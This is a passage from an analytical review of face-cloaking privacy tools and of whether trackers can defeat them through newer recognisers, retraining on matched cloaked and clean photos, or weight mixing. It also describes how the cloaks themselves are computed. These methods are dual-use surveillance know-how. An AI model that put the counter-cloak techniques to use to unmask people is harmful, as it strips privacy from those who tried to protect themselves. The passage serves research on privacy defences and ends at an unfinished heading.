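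Zhong and Deng had already measured the effect of masking the gallery photos in 2022. With one surrogate and one target extractor, their method, OPOM, protected 78.0% of masked probes when the gallery photos were clean, but only 20.1% when the gallery photos carried the same mask. To fix this, they computed several masks per person and also pushed these away from each other. With five masks, protection between differently masked photos recovered to about 83%, but protection against clean gallery photos dropped to about 66%.

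Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed *Protego* around this problem, which they argue affects existing cloaks in general. The Fawkes team had presented such matching as an advantage, because it keeps the tracker from noticing that anything is wrong.

Protego keeps a reusable pattern but computes it so that the user's cloaked photos differ from one another. The loss function has two main parts. One is the average similarity between each cloaked photo and its original, which the software tries to reduce. The other is −log det G, where G is a table of the similarities between all the cloaked photos in a batch. For two embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity s, the determinant is

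det G = 1 − s².

If the embeddings are nearly the same, with s = 0.9, the determinant is 0.19 and the penalty is about 1.7. If they are at right angles, s is 0, the determinant is 1 and the penalty is 0. For larger batches, the determinant reflects the volume that the embeddings span, so the software can reduce the penalty only by spreading them out. This is meant to make the extractor too sensitive to small differences between cloaked photos, such as a slight change of expression.

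The design also handles turned heads, a weakness of flat masks. The software stores the pattern as a texture on a standard map of the face, where each position corresponds to a part such as the tip of the nose. For each new photo, another network estimates where these parts appear, and the software bends the texture to fit. This takes 93 milliseconds per photo on a fast graphics card. In videos, bending the texture avoids the phantom faces that appear when a frontal mask lies over a turned head.

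Wang and colleagues measured recall instead of rank-1 accuracy. If the database holds 100 photos of the user, the system returns the 100 closest photos, and recall is the share of these that show the user. They tested 20 celebrities in a FaceScrub database of about 41,000 photos. The main target was an extractor that they had not used as a surrogate, though several of the nine surrogates shared its training data or network design. Without cloaks, recall was 71.7%. When only the queries or only the database photos were cloaked, Protego cut recall to 1% or less, and earlier methods also did well. When both were cloaked, Protego cut recall to 18.1%, while Chameleon and OPOM reduced it only modestly.

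In an ablation, the team removed the part of the loss that spreads the cloaked photos out. Recall with cloaks on both sides then rose to 78.5%, higher than with no protection at all. Ordinary photos of one person vary with light, age and pose, so the extractor fails to match some of them. A common cloak pattern moves the photos to the wrong place in feature space but also removes some of that variation, so the extractor matches them to each other more often. Users of such a cloak would be harder to identify from a street camera, but someone with one of their cloaked photos could find the others more easily than if none were cloaked.

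Protego reduces this risk but does not remove it, because at 18% recall a search for a user with 100 photos still returns about 18 of them. Masks computed on an ensemble of three extractors reduced recall from 98% to 34% against MagFace and from 82% to 20% against FaceNet. Both models had less in common with the surrogates.

### A mask from a single photo

A person who wants privacy may be reluctant to send a dozen photos of themselves to the server that computes their mask. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) presents FaceCloak, which needs only one photo. FaceCloak computes the photo's embedding and passes it to Arc2Face, a generator that produces new pictures of the same face. It uses eight synthetic pictures with different poses, expressions and lighting instead of more photos from the user.

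The software then picks two photos of other people from a gallery, the closest to the user and the farthest away. It searches for a mask that moves all eight embeddings away from the first person and towards the second. It allows larger changes in boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth, and in areas with fine detail, where people notice noise less. During the search, it also learns a map that gives extra weight to other pixels that turn out to matter.

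Like OPOM, FaceCloak applies the mask to the probe. On Zhong and Deng's benchmark of ordinary people, its average rank-1 protection across six extractors was 85–88%, depending on the surrogate. For celebrities it was about 81%. These averages are higher than those Yahn and colleagues quote for all 11 earlier single-mask methods, of which AdvCloak came closest.

The comparison favours FaceCloak, though, because it could change pixels around the eyes, nose and mouth by up to 32 steps, while the limit elsewhere was 8, as in the earlier work. A version without any of the three mechanisms gave 76.6% protection for ordinary people, which Yahn and colleagues describe as comparable to earlier methods. Adding the boxes around the facial features raised this to 85.8%, and the other two mechanisms together added one point. Most of the improvement therefore came with the higher limit around those features.

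The synthetic pictures are the more useful advance. Masks computed from eight real photos did slightly better on the surrogate, but the two kinds performed equally well on other extractors, so users can get a mask of similar quality while revealing much less. The software steers every photo towards the same distant person, so the masked photos may well match each other. The team did not test this, because it compared masked probes only with clean gallery photos.

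### Which adaptive trackers the teams tested

All five designs have to work after the tracker has had time to respond. The experiments cover only a few of the possible responses:

| Cloak | Photos that carried it | Tracker's responses tested |
|---|---|---|
| LowKey | Gallery | Blur, JPEG compression |
| OPOM | Probe, or both | Storing masked photos in the gallery |
| Chameleon | Gallery | JPEG compression, Gaussian and median filters |
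| Protego | Gallery, probe or both | The same, plus resizing |
| FaceCloak | Probe | Added noise, blur, JPEG compression, changes in brightness and contrast |

The cloaks mostly withstood this processing. For example, JPEG compression raised Rekognition's rank-50 accuracy on LowKey photos only from 2.4% to 3.8%, and Protego's recall hardly changed under any of the filters. But these are general-purpose operations, and several designers had included similar ones when computing their cloaks. None of the teams reports a test against an extractor trained on matched cloaked and uncloaked photos, or against generative software that restores a clean face before matching.

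FaceCloak dates from 2026, but its main test also omits newer recognisers, as all six extractors use methods from 2021 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues find the same pattern in their survey of protective perturbations, where most evaluations involve "static or weakly adaptive adversaries". They recommend that future benchmarks for face cloaks include both restoration and a change of recogniser.

Some of the teams explain why they did not go further. Cherepanova and colleagues concede that "specially engineered robust systems" might get around LowKey. Chow and colleagues consider a tracker who runs Chameleon to reproduce a user's mask and remove it, but they call this infeasible because it would require the same clean photos and random starting values. That is a fair answer if the tracker needs the exact mask, but a tracker could instead train an extractor to ignore such masks in general.

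Wang and colleagues accept that fine-tuning the recogniser on cloaked faces might weaken Protego, but they set this aside because someone would have to label the photos by hand, which is impractical for a large search engine. This holds for cloaked photos that a tracker scrapes from the web. But Protego's code is public, and collections such as FaceScrub already come with names, so a tracker can run the code on them to produce as many labelled pairs of cloaked and uncloaked faces as it needs.

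## The argument that the tracker wins by moving last

Each new cloak after Fawkes repaired a weakness in earlier ones, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that there can be no arms race between users and trackers. The user has to act first and cannot revise the move, while the tracker acts later and can try again. In their view, this order decides the outcome however good cloaks become.

### From one round to many

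They set out the argument as two games. The first has a single round and matches the way the designers of Fawkes and LowKey had tested their tools:

1. The user takes photographs X, which carry the names Y, and computes cloaked versions X′.
2. The tracker collects X′ and Y and trains a recogniser f on them.
3. The recogniser receives a new, uncloaked photograph x of the user, whose correct name is y.

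The user wins if f(x) ≠ y and X′ still looks close enough to X. The cloak only has to work against the one recogniser that the tracker trains in step 2.

In practice, people keep posting photos and trackers keep scraping them, so the second game has many rounds. In each round, the user posts new photos with the best cloak available at the time, and the tracker adds them to those it already has. Both sides may change their methods between rounds.

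This gives the tracker an option that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call a retroactive defence. Suppose Alice posts photos in 2021, 2023 and 2025, each time with the newest cloak. In 2024, a tracker obtains a recogniser that works on her 2021 photos despite their cloak. From then on, it can use those photos alone to identify her and ignore everything she posts later, even if her 2025 cloak defeats every existing recogniser.

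One of the co-authors, Carlini (2022), in *A Last-Minute Keynote Talk for DLS*, reduced the argument to the order of two logical symbols. Research on adversarial examples supports the claim

∀f ∃δ: for every model f, there is a perturbation δ that fools it.

The user of a cloak needs something much stronger:

∃δ ∀f: there is a single perturbation δ that fools every model f, including models that nobody has built yet.

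The weaker claim does not imply the stronger one, just as every lock can have a key without one key opening every lock.

The argument rests on four premises:

1. A user cannot re-cloak a photo that a tracker has already scraped.
2. Faces change slowly, so an old photo stays useful for years.
3. The tracker chooses its method after the user has posted the photo, and can choose again later.
4. Some later method will read the cloaked photo while it is still useful.

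If all four premises are true, the tracker eventually holds a readable photo of the user, and no cloak the user applies later can change that. That is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues deny that there is an arms race. But the first three premises only establish that a cloak has to last for years against methods its designer can't foresee. The conclusion that it will fail depends on the fourth, which is a prediction about technology. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on their paper, notes that the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept such a final conclusion.

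### A scraped photo cannot be re-cloaked

The same dispute arose over art. The group that built Fawkes later released Glaze, which alters pictures so that image generators fail to imitate the artist's style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) defeated Glaze and two similar tools with off-the-shelf image processing. They argued that the weakness was inherent, because artists "have to act first". The Glaze team replied by comparing the tool to virus scanners and spam filters, which are valuable although nobody can guarantee they will stop future threats. The team said it would improve Glaze as new attacks appeared, and artists would "re-glaze their images as needed".

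Re-cloaking changes the copy on the user's own page, which helps against a tracker who has not collected the photo yet, but it does nothing about copies in existing databases. The comparison with virus scanners fails here because an updated scanner protects the same computer as the old one, while an updated cloak never reaches the tracker's copy. The Glaze team accepts on its project page that a future algorithm could leave previously protected art vulnerable, and cites Radiya-Dixit and colleagues for the problem.

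The premise assumes that the tracker has kept the photographs. A tracker that had stored only the embeddings would have to scrape the web again before it could use a new extractor, and by then the user might have replaced the photos. Clearview's database, however, holds the images themselves.

### Faces change slowly

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite a 2010 study as evidence that a recogniser trained on photos of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30. Wenger and colleagues, who include several of Fawkes's designers, agree that this is a major problem for protective tools. Most people keep the same face throughout adulthood, and a tool has to hide it from many opponents over many years.

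One reply is that people age, so a cloak only has to hold until the photo no longer resembles the user. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues allow for this, claiming only that a cloak must work until the user's features naturally change. One study covering a decade is also weak evidence about 20 or 30 years, and the premise is presumably weaker for someone who posts photos at 14.

Still, ageing offers limited relief. A user who keeps posting gives the tracker newer photos, and one taken at age 30 can serve as a reference for the next decade. Old photos will also stay useful for longer if recognisers get better at matching faces across ages. Ten years is a long time for a cloak to last, given that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found recognisers that defeated Fawkes and LowKey within a year of each tool's release.

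### The tracker chooses its method later

Moving later gives the tracker more information as well as more time. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain that a procedure for altering images produces a fixed distribution of altered images if it does not depend on the model it is meant to fool. The model's owner can draw samples from that distribution and train on them. A cloaking tool is such a procedure because it uses surrogate models and has no access to the tracker's model.

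The tracker does not need a tool's source code to train against it. The Glaze team keeps its code closed to make adaptive attacks harder, but anyone who can run a tool can collect its output. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues needed only the tools' output to train against Fawkes and LowKey. The user, by contrast, has no access to the tracker's recogniser. Zhang and colleagues write that the tracker's side has "the asset in hand and unlimited attempts".

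A tracker who could defeat a cloak might not bother, because the operators of large systems usually want to recognise people in general, and few of those people use cloaks. A recogniser that resists cloaks may also be slightly less accurate on everyone else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore propose combining it with a more accurate one. The system could run both and show a human operator both names, or it could run the accurate recogniser first and use the robust one only when the best match is weak. They set the threshold so that fewer than 2% of ordinary photos would need both. The second method works because a cloak moves the user's reference photos away from their real face without moving anyone else's photos close to it, so a new photo of the user usually has no close match.

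Users could respond by working together. Bob could cloak his photos so that their embeddings match those of Alice's real face, and the accurate recogniser would then confidently identify her as Bob. But the tracker could check whether the matching photo is cloaked and, if so, use the robust recogniser instead. Bob would have had to fool that check too, before he knew it would exist, so the tracker again wins by moving last.

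A waiting tracker, which knows nothing of cloaks, needs no special motive to defeat them, because it upgrades to recognise everybody better. Wenger and colleagues accept that such "passive improvements" can overcome a cloak, and they note that an industry worth $3.86 billion in 2020 has ample resources to make them. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) describes a similar effect in tools that protect pictures from AI editing, where standard processing can unintentionally weaken the protection. The tracker must run its whole gallery through the new extractor after an upgrade, but it would do that whether or not anyone used cloaks. A tracker's low motive to defeat cloaks therefore protects users only if doing so takes more effort than a routine upgrade.

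A tracker that has only cloaked photos of Alice cannot directly measure whether its method works on her, but it can test the method on other people. It collects clean photos of them, cloaks some with the same tool, puts the cloaked photos in a gallery and searches with the clean ones. Correct matches suggest that the method will also work on other users of the tool. The tracker cannot run this test for a tool it doesn't have.

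A human operator can also compare a camera frame with the gallery photo the system returns. The cloak leaves Alice recognisable to people, so it can't prevent this comparison. Such checks are fallible, and Wenger and colleagues warn that police often make rushed identifications from partial matches.

In many cases, the tracker can keep all the photos without knowing which have become readable, because under nearest-neighbour matching one readable photo of Alice is enough to identify her. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues observed this when they cloaked half of a user's photos with an early version of Fawkes and the other half with a stronger version. The stronger cloaks did not restore the user's protection.

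### Some later method will read the photo

One reason to expect such a method is that a cloak has to leave the person recognisable to human viewers, so the photo must still contain enough information to identify them. A recogniser that relied on the same features as people do could use that information. This makes it likely that such a recogniser is possible, but not that anyone will build one within ten years.

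Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about protective perturbations. They argue that neural networks are structurally vulnerable to adversarial examples because they rely on faint patterns that people ignore, and that a decade of new designs has not fixed this. They may well be right, but this supports only the weaker of Carlini's two claims. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make the same distinction about CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. Their version resisted LowKey's cloaks but is still vulnerable to adversarial examples, so someone could design a new cloak against it. That cloak would protect new photos but not old ones.

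How quickly could a good cloak fail? For illustration only, suppose that it has a 90% chance of surviving each new recogniser and that each outcome is independent of the others. The probability that it survives n recognisers is then 0.9ⁿ:

| New recognisers | Probability that the cloak survives all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.12 |

The cloak's chance of having survived every recogniser falls below one half at the seventh. The tracker needs only one recogniser to succeed, because it can keep using that one. If the cloak had a 99% chance of surviving each recogniser, it would still have an 82% chance of surviving twenty.

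Treating recognisers as independent is a simplification, because they often share training photos, network designs and training methods. A cloak that fools one will therefore probably fool similar ones, which helps the user. If all recognisers reacted identically, a cloak that survived one would survive them all, and the probability of surviving twenty would still be 0.90.

The 90% need not stay constant, though. A new kind of network may resist a whole class of old perturbations, and an adaptive tracker chooses its recogniser because it works on cloaked photos. Resistance also does not rise steadily with each release. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested perturbations from 2015 on later networks for recognising everyday objects. One network from May 2018 still had the right answer among its top five for 79% of the altered images, while four networks from 2019 did so for between 61% and 76%.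 The calculation shows how a small risk accumulates over repeated attempts, but the rate has to be measured on real recognisers.

### Could secret randomness protect the user?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raise perhaps the best technical objection in a footnote to their own paper. A tracker can train against a public tool because the tool alters everyone's photos in much the same way. Suppose the software instead drew a secret random key for each user, which determined the kind of pattern it added. The tracker could still run the tool, but only with its own keys. If training on those cloaks did not help it recognise Alice in her cloaked photos, having the tool would be of little use.

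*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) supports the general idea from a different field, in which attackers use a chip's power consumption to work out what it is computing. A fixed, public way of disturbing the data reduced one attacking network's accuracy to 45.5%, but retraining on disturbed data raised it to 56.5%. The study concludes that a fixed public rule is mere obfuscation and that a fresh secret pattern each time would be more likely to resist attack. A photograph offers less opportunity for this, because the user chooses one pattern when posting it and the tracker can then study that pattern indefinitely.

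Making cloaks differ from one another is not enough to stop a tracker from learning to ignore them. Shan and colleagues gave every photo its own cloak, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues could still train a recogniser that worked on cloaked photos of people it had never seen. The newer masks of Yahn and colleagues differ between users, but the same public procedure produces them all. A secret key would have to make different users' cloaks so unlike each other that learning to ignore thousands of them would not help with the next. This may be hard, because every cloak has to fool similar extractors within the same limit on visible change, and so may have to exploit the same weaknesses. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the design of such a cloak an open problem, and add that it would still fail against a waiting tracker, who doesn't train on cloaks.

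*Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection* (Oh, Fritz and Schiele, 2017) had already formalised the case for randomness as a game. The user picks a perturbation i and the recogniser picks a countermeasure j, such as blurring or cropping, without either knowing the other's choice. The recogniser's payoff is the recognition rate pᵢⱼ, and the user's is 1 − pᵢⱼ. A theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928 implies that the user can choose perturbations at random, with suitable probabilities, so that the expected recognition rate never exceeds a certain value, whatever the recogniser does.

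An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that there are two perturbations and two countermeasures, with these recognition rates:

| | Countermeasure 1 | Countermeasure 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 80% | 20% |
| Perturbation B | 20% | 80% |

A user who always chose A would be recognised 80% of the time once the recogniser had adapted to that choice. Choosing between A and B by coin toss lowers the expected rate to 50% against either countermeasure.

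This guarantee assumes that the recogniser makes one choice from a known list. A tracker who keeps the photo can try both countermeasures. One of them is right for that photo, so the recognition rate is at least 80% again if an operator can tell which result is correct. Oh and colleagues also assume a fixed model that both sides know. They say that the game could be extended to a recogniser that retrains, but that the mathematics of such games is an open question. They also say that their framework "cannot do much about the unknown strategies", which include future recognisers.

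### When the user moves last

The order of moves reverses in evasion, where the user alters the probe instead of the reference photos. Suppose a station installs a face recognition camera. Someone who wants to pass unnoticed can study similar systems and design a pattern for their glasses that fools the current model. If the operator updates the model, that person can design another pattern. The operator has to commit to a model that withstands any pattern people design afterwards. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore say that evasion favours the side that attacks the model. Gilmer and colleagues observe that most research on defending models assumes this order, in which the defender goes first and must resist every attack that could follow.

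The advantage depends on the system making its decision at that moment. If the station stores its footage, the operator can search again with the frame showing the patterned glasses when a better recogniser arrives. The same applies to evasion masks such as OPOM and FaceCloak, because the probe is a masked photo that the user has posted online. Once a tracker has saved that photo, the user can't change its mask, just as they can't change a Fawkes cloak in a saved photo.

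## Do cloaks survive newer recognisers?

In 2021, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the main test of whether later recognisers can identify people in cloaked photos, using the published cloaking tools and feature extractors of different ages. Nobody had trained these extractors with cloaks in mind, so the test imitates a tracker who waits for a newer recogniser.

### The 2021 test

The team used over 50,000 FaceScrub photos of 530 celebrities. For each celebrity, 70% of the photos went into the gallery, which represented pictures the tracker had scraped, and the other 30% served as probes. The team randomly chose one celebrity as the user and cloaked all of that person's gallery photos, leaving everyone else's uncloaked. The tracker identified each of the user's probes by finding its nearest neighbour in the gallery. The team repeated this with 20 different users and averaged the error rates.

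They tested three tools in their strongest modes: Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020), LowKey (January 2021) and Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021). They ordered seven extractors by the date when the network design, training data and training method had all become public. Five were established models, namely FaceNet, WebFace, VGG-Face, Celeb1M and ArcFace. The newest were MagFace, from March 2021, and a version of OpenAI's CLIP that they had adapted to faces.

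Fawkes 0.3 substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, its surrogate. It failed on all the other recognisers, including some that were older than the tool. Version 1.0 caused 100% errors on its own surrogate, Celeb1M, and also worked on FaceNet, VGG-Face and ArcFace, but it failed on MagFace and CLIP. A user could not easily have predicted the failure on MagFace, which belongs to the same family of networks as Celeb1M and was trained on the same photo collection, though with a different method.

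LowKey worked against all the established extractors and MagFace, and failed only against the adapted CLIP. All three tools showed the same pattern on PubFig, a collection of about 11,000 photos of 150 celebrities.

### How CLIP resisted LowKey

OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned pictures and did not design it to recognise faces. Used unchanged as a feature extractor, it correctly identified 83% of FaceScrub probes. But it was unusually resistant to cloaks. Its error rate was 29% for LowKey users, compared with 17% for people in general.

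To make it more accurate, the team trained it further on two face collections, pairing each photo with a caption that gave the person's number. Accuracy rose above 95%, but CLIP lost most of its resistance to cloaks. The team then used a technique that other researchers had recently published, and averaged the two versions of the network, weight by weight:

θ = α · θ_tuned + (1 − α) · θ_original.

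Here θ stands for all the numbers in the network that training sets, and α is the share taken from the face-trained version. With α = 0.6, a weight of 0.5 in the face-trained version and 0.3 in the original becomes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42. LowKey doubled the mixed network's error rate, from 8% on ordinary probes to 16% for LowKey users, but the tracker still named the user correctly in 84% of probes.

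A waiting tracker probably would not have built this network. If it wanted only the most accurate recogniser, it would have chosen MagFace, which identified 96.6% of ordinary probes, and LowKey still worked on MagFace. Mixing the weights also made the face-trained CLIP less accurate, so a tracker would have had a reason to do it only if it cared about resistance to altered images. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also knew of no face recognition system built on CLIP. Their result shows that methods available in 2021 could recognise faces cloaked by LowKey, but not that a routine upgrade would have done so.

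### Old cloaks beside new ones

The same experiments included the user who had cloaked half their gallery photos with Fawkes version 0.3 and half with version 1.0. The tracker used the Celeb1M extractor. Version 1.0 on its own gives complete protection against that extractor, but the tracker misidentified only 6% of this user's probes. Version 0.3 does not work on Celeb1M, so the tracker could still identify the user from the photos cloaked with that version.

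### What the release dates show

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that new training techniques had already broken both tools within a year. The dates support a weaker conclusion:

| Cloak | Recogniser | Which came first? | Did the cloak work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | MagFace (March 2021) | Cloak | No, but it had also failed on older recognisers |
| Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | MagFace (March 2021) | Recogniser, by a month | No |
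| LowKey (January 2021) | MagFace (March 2021) | Cloak | Yes |
| LowKey (January 2021) | Adapted CLIP (original released January 2021) | Same month, but the team adapted CLIP later | No |

The failure of Fawkes 0.3 is little evidence about whether cloaks stop working on newer recognisers, because the tool did not transfer even to recognisers that already existed. Fawkes 1.0 failed on a recogniser slightly older than itself. Only LowKey both worked on the established extractors and was then tested on a ready-made recogniser published after it, where it still worked.

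A better explanation is that a cloak fails when the recogniser differs in some important way from the surrogate models used to make the cloak. New recognisers often differ in this way, so waiting still helps the tracker, but a recogniser's age is only a rough guide to whether it will defeat a given cloak.

### A longer series from object recognition

Seven extractors are too few to show a trend, which is why the team also ran the object-recognition test mentioned earlier. It used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, because many networks for it are public and their dates cover several years. The team altered test images to fool four networks that were current in 2015, changing no pixel by more than 16 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. The four together had put the right answer among their top five guesses for 93% of the original images. For the altered images, this fell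 to 0%. The team then showed the same altered images to later networks, including these:

| Network | Date | Top five, original images | Top five, altered images | First guess, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 93% | 36% | 8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | November 2016 | 95% | 44% | 15% |
| Dual Path Network | July 2017 | 95% | 58% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 98% | 79% | 49% |
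| ECA-ResNet-101 | October 2019 | 96% | 66% | 34% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 97% | 86% | 57% |

The alterations became less effective over five years, but they still caused errors. The top prediction of ViT-16, a vision transformer, was correct for 83% of the original images but only 57% of the altered ones. A cloak that kept a similar effect would still be of some use.

Here too, the networks differ in more than age. ResNet-101 is a deeper version of ResNet-50, one of the four networks the team set out to fool, whereas a vision transformer has a quite different design. The 2018 network in the table has the same basic design as the 2016 one but is larger and was trained on far more images, which may explain much of its resistance. This is little reassurance for users, because companies that build face recognisers also tend to move to larger networks and more data.

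### How far the 2021 results generalise

The face tests favoured the user in some ways. The photos were already aligned and of a fixed size, so the cloaks did not have to survive unknown preprocessing. The team also counted only the top match, so a correct match ranked lower did not count against the cloak.

Other features of the experiments may have favoured the tracker. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention the carefully prepared collections and the single user in each run. The choice of celebrities could also matter, because several of the extractors were trained on large collections of celebrity photos, which may have included clean pictures of the people who played the user. An extractor that had never seen the user might be less able to recognise them in cloaked photos. The team did not test any commercial service.

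### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent evidence on newer recognisers comes from Parlayıcı and colleagues, who computed protective changes against recognisers from 2016–2019 and tested the same files on three newer ones. They did not run Fawkes or LowKey. The newer recognisers were trained on photo collections described in 2021 and 2022. One is a small network of a type meant for phones, and the other two are larger.

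They tested a standard method and a stronger one that concentrates its changes on the face. They also computed each in two ways, either ignoring the alignment step or including it, as LowKey does. The table gives the share of photos that a recogniser with proper alignment no longer matched to the unaltered original:

| Protective change | Four older recognisers, average | Small newer recogniser | Two larger newer recognisers |
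|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, alignment ignored | 24.4% | 5.9% | 0.6% and 0.7% |
| Standard, alignment included | 74.6% | 62.2% | 38.6% and 42.0% |
| Stronger, alignment ignored | 86.0% | 73.1% | 25.8% and 20.5% |
| Stronger, alignment included | 98.2% | 97.5% | 81.6% and 78.4% |

Protection was lower on the newer recognisers in every row, and the larger networks resisted the cloaks best. The loss depended heavily on how well the designer had computed the cloak. The standard method without alignment became almost useless, while the stronger method with alignment still protected about four photos in five on the larger networks. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of age, because the older recognisers also served as surrogates for one another. Each was tested on cloaks computed without it, but it resembled the networks used to compute them more than the newer recognisers did.

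Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, report a more favourable result for a new cloak called ARFP, in which a neural network produces the mask from the photo and a secret key. In tests on ten people and eight recognisers, average protection was 95.9%. It was about 99% on two networks trained on the newer collections, Glint360K and WebFace600K, and lowest, at 88%, on a network trained on the older MS-Celeb-1M. Newer training data alone is therefore not enough to defeat a cloak. With only ten people tested, though, the differences between recognisers are uncertain.

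Wang and colleagues, who designed Protego, tested it on each of their recognisers in turn, including some trained with AdaFace, using masks computed on other recognisers. When both the gallery and the probe were cloaked, recall fell to between a half and a fifth of its normal level. This is useful evidence that the cloaks transfer between recognisers, but AdaFace dates from 2022, three years before they published the results.

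*AuraMask* reports recent figures for LowKey. ArcFace and VGGFace matched 97% of LowKey photos to their unaltered originals, and FaceNet matched 47%. These figures don't show that newer recognisers defeat LowKey, because all three recognisers are older than it. LowKey also worked on these models when Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested versions from the same software library. The low protection in *AuraMask* probably reflects the comparison with the photo's own original, which is a harder test for a cloak. When the comparison used two different photos of the same person, LowKey did better than Fawkes and about as well as *AuraMask*'s stronger filters.

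None of these 2025 and 2026 papers tests photos cloaked with Fawkes or LowKey in 2021 on a recogniser from the past few years. Nor could they test their own new cloaks on recognisers that had not yet been released. Testing old cloaked photos on newer recognisers would be simple, because the files do not change and anyone can keep them. Without such tests, the evidence for real ageing over more than a few months comes from ImageNet and from protective changes computed on deliberately old surrogates.

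### Commercial services

Commercial recognisers can change without notice, as Azure did in early 2021. The cause of that change is unknown, so it is weak evidence about routine upgrades.

Parlayıcı and colleagues also tested their protective changes on two current services. On Amazon Rekognition, the stronger method protected 18% of photos and the standard one 8%, compared with 100% and 72% in the usual laboratory test without alignment. The Rekognition rates depend on the similarity threshold, which the team could not set to match the laboratory error rate. On Face++, the standard method protected 13%. Including alignment raised protection on Face++ by 27 percentage points for one method and 43 for the other, so part of the shortfall came from a poor match to the service's preprocessing rather than from a better extractor.

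## Do cloaks survive retraining on cloaked photos, detection and cleaning?

A tracker that knows which cloaking tools people use can run the tools itself and train a recogniser on the cloaked photos, instead of waiting for a better recogniser. Fawkes is open source, and both LowKey and DoNotPay, a legal chatbot company, have offered cloaking through a website. Shan and colleagues had not tested Fawkes against such a tracker. In 2021, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a recogniser this way, and it defeated all three tools they tested.

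### Training on matched pairs

As outlined earlier, the tracker cloaks photos of other people whose names it knows and trains on each original together with its cloaked copy. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used the photos of 265 people, half of those in FaceScrub. They cloaked photos of all 265 with Fawkes 0.3, of 150 with LowKey and of 50 with Fawkes 1.0. They then took the WebFace extractor, which all three tools could fool, and added a classifier layer that gives each of the 265 names a probability. In simplified form, they trained the whole network to reduce

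−log p(y | x) − log p(y | C(x)),

where x is an original photo, C(x) is its cloaked copy, y is the person's name and p is the probability that the network gives to that name. Suppose that the network gives the right name a probability of 0.9 for the original but only 0.1 for the cloaked copy. The loss is then 0.11 + 2.30 = 2.41. If both probabilities were 0.8, the loss would be only 0.45. The network therefore does best by relying on features that identify the person in both versions, and this brings the two embeddings together.

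The team trained for 500 steps of 32 photos each, then discarded the classifier layer and kept the extractor. That is 16,000 photos, whereas training a good extractor from scratch takes millions.

In the two-number example, Alice's cloaked photo was at (8, 0), her new photo at (0.5, 0.5) and Bob's photo at (2, 2). Suppose that retraining moves her cloaked photo to (1, 1) and leaves the other two where they were. Her new photo is now √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.7 from her cloaked one and still 2.1 from Bob's, so the recogniser returns "Alice". Retraining does not have to move the cloaked photo all the way to (1, 0), where an uncloaked photo of her would be, as long as it ends up closer to her new photo than Bob's is.

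This helps the tracker only if the training generalises to people outside the matched pairs. To test this, the team chose each user from the other half of FaceScrub, cloaked all their gallery photos and matched uncloaked probes by nearest neighbour. Before retraining, the extractor misidentified 55–77% of the users' probes, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected people. After retraining, its error rate for cloaked users was no higher than for the average user. The gallery still contained the 265 people from the training pairs, which made the tracker's task harder by adding possible wrong matches.

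The same extractor also resisted all three tools on PubFig, although it had seen no PubFig photos in training. Both collections consist of celebrities and may share some people, so this is better evidence that the resistance extends to new photos than that it extends to new people.

The team repeated the main experiment with classifiers, the kind of recogniser that Fawkes was mainly designed to fool. Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey caused errors on at least 93% of probes when the tracker trained a simple classifier layer on top of a fixed extractor, and on 73–77% when the tracker retrained the whole network or used nearest-neighbour matching. Matched pairs brought the users' error rate close to everyone else's in all of these cases. Training on cloaked images did not corrupt the recogniser, contrary to what Ben Zhao of the Fawkes team had predicted.

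The team trained a single extractor on the output of all three tools, so the experiment can't show whether an extractor trained only on Fawkes would resist LowKey, or whether either extractor would help against a tool that the tracker cannot run.

### Why a fixed cloak is easier to resist

Adversarial training, the standard way to make a model robust, tries to solve

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ) ],

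where θ stands for the network's weights, L is its loss and δ is any perturbation within the permitted size. The inner maximum is the search for the most damaging perturbation, which the software has to repeat as the network changes.

Training on matched pairs replaces this with

minimise over θ the average of [ L(θ, x) + L(θ, C(x)) ].

Training no longer requires a search for the worst perturbation. The tool that produces C(x) doesn't use θ, so the tracker can compute C(x) once, before training begins. The network only has to learn to ignore this tool's patterns when identifying people. It may remain vulnerable to other perturbations, but Alice's posted photos contain only those made by this tool.

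Retraining can only recover information that is still in the photograph. In *CamPro*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed that information by changing the colour settings inside a camera, so that its pictures revealed little about identity but software could still detect people and their movements. Face identification accuracy fell to 0.3%. They report that the protection also held against recognisers retrained on such pictures, even when the opponent knew the exact settings. They had also considered inverting the colours, but anyone can reverse that.

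As a result, the pictures look wrong. Zhu and colleagues add a second network that makes them more pleasant to view but obscures the faces, because they also want to stop human viewers from recognising people. This suits a camera that monitors falls in a care home but not a profile picture, which friends need to recognise.

### Detecting cloaked photos

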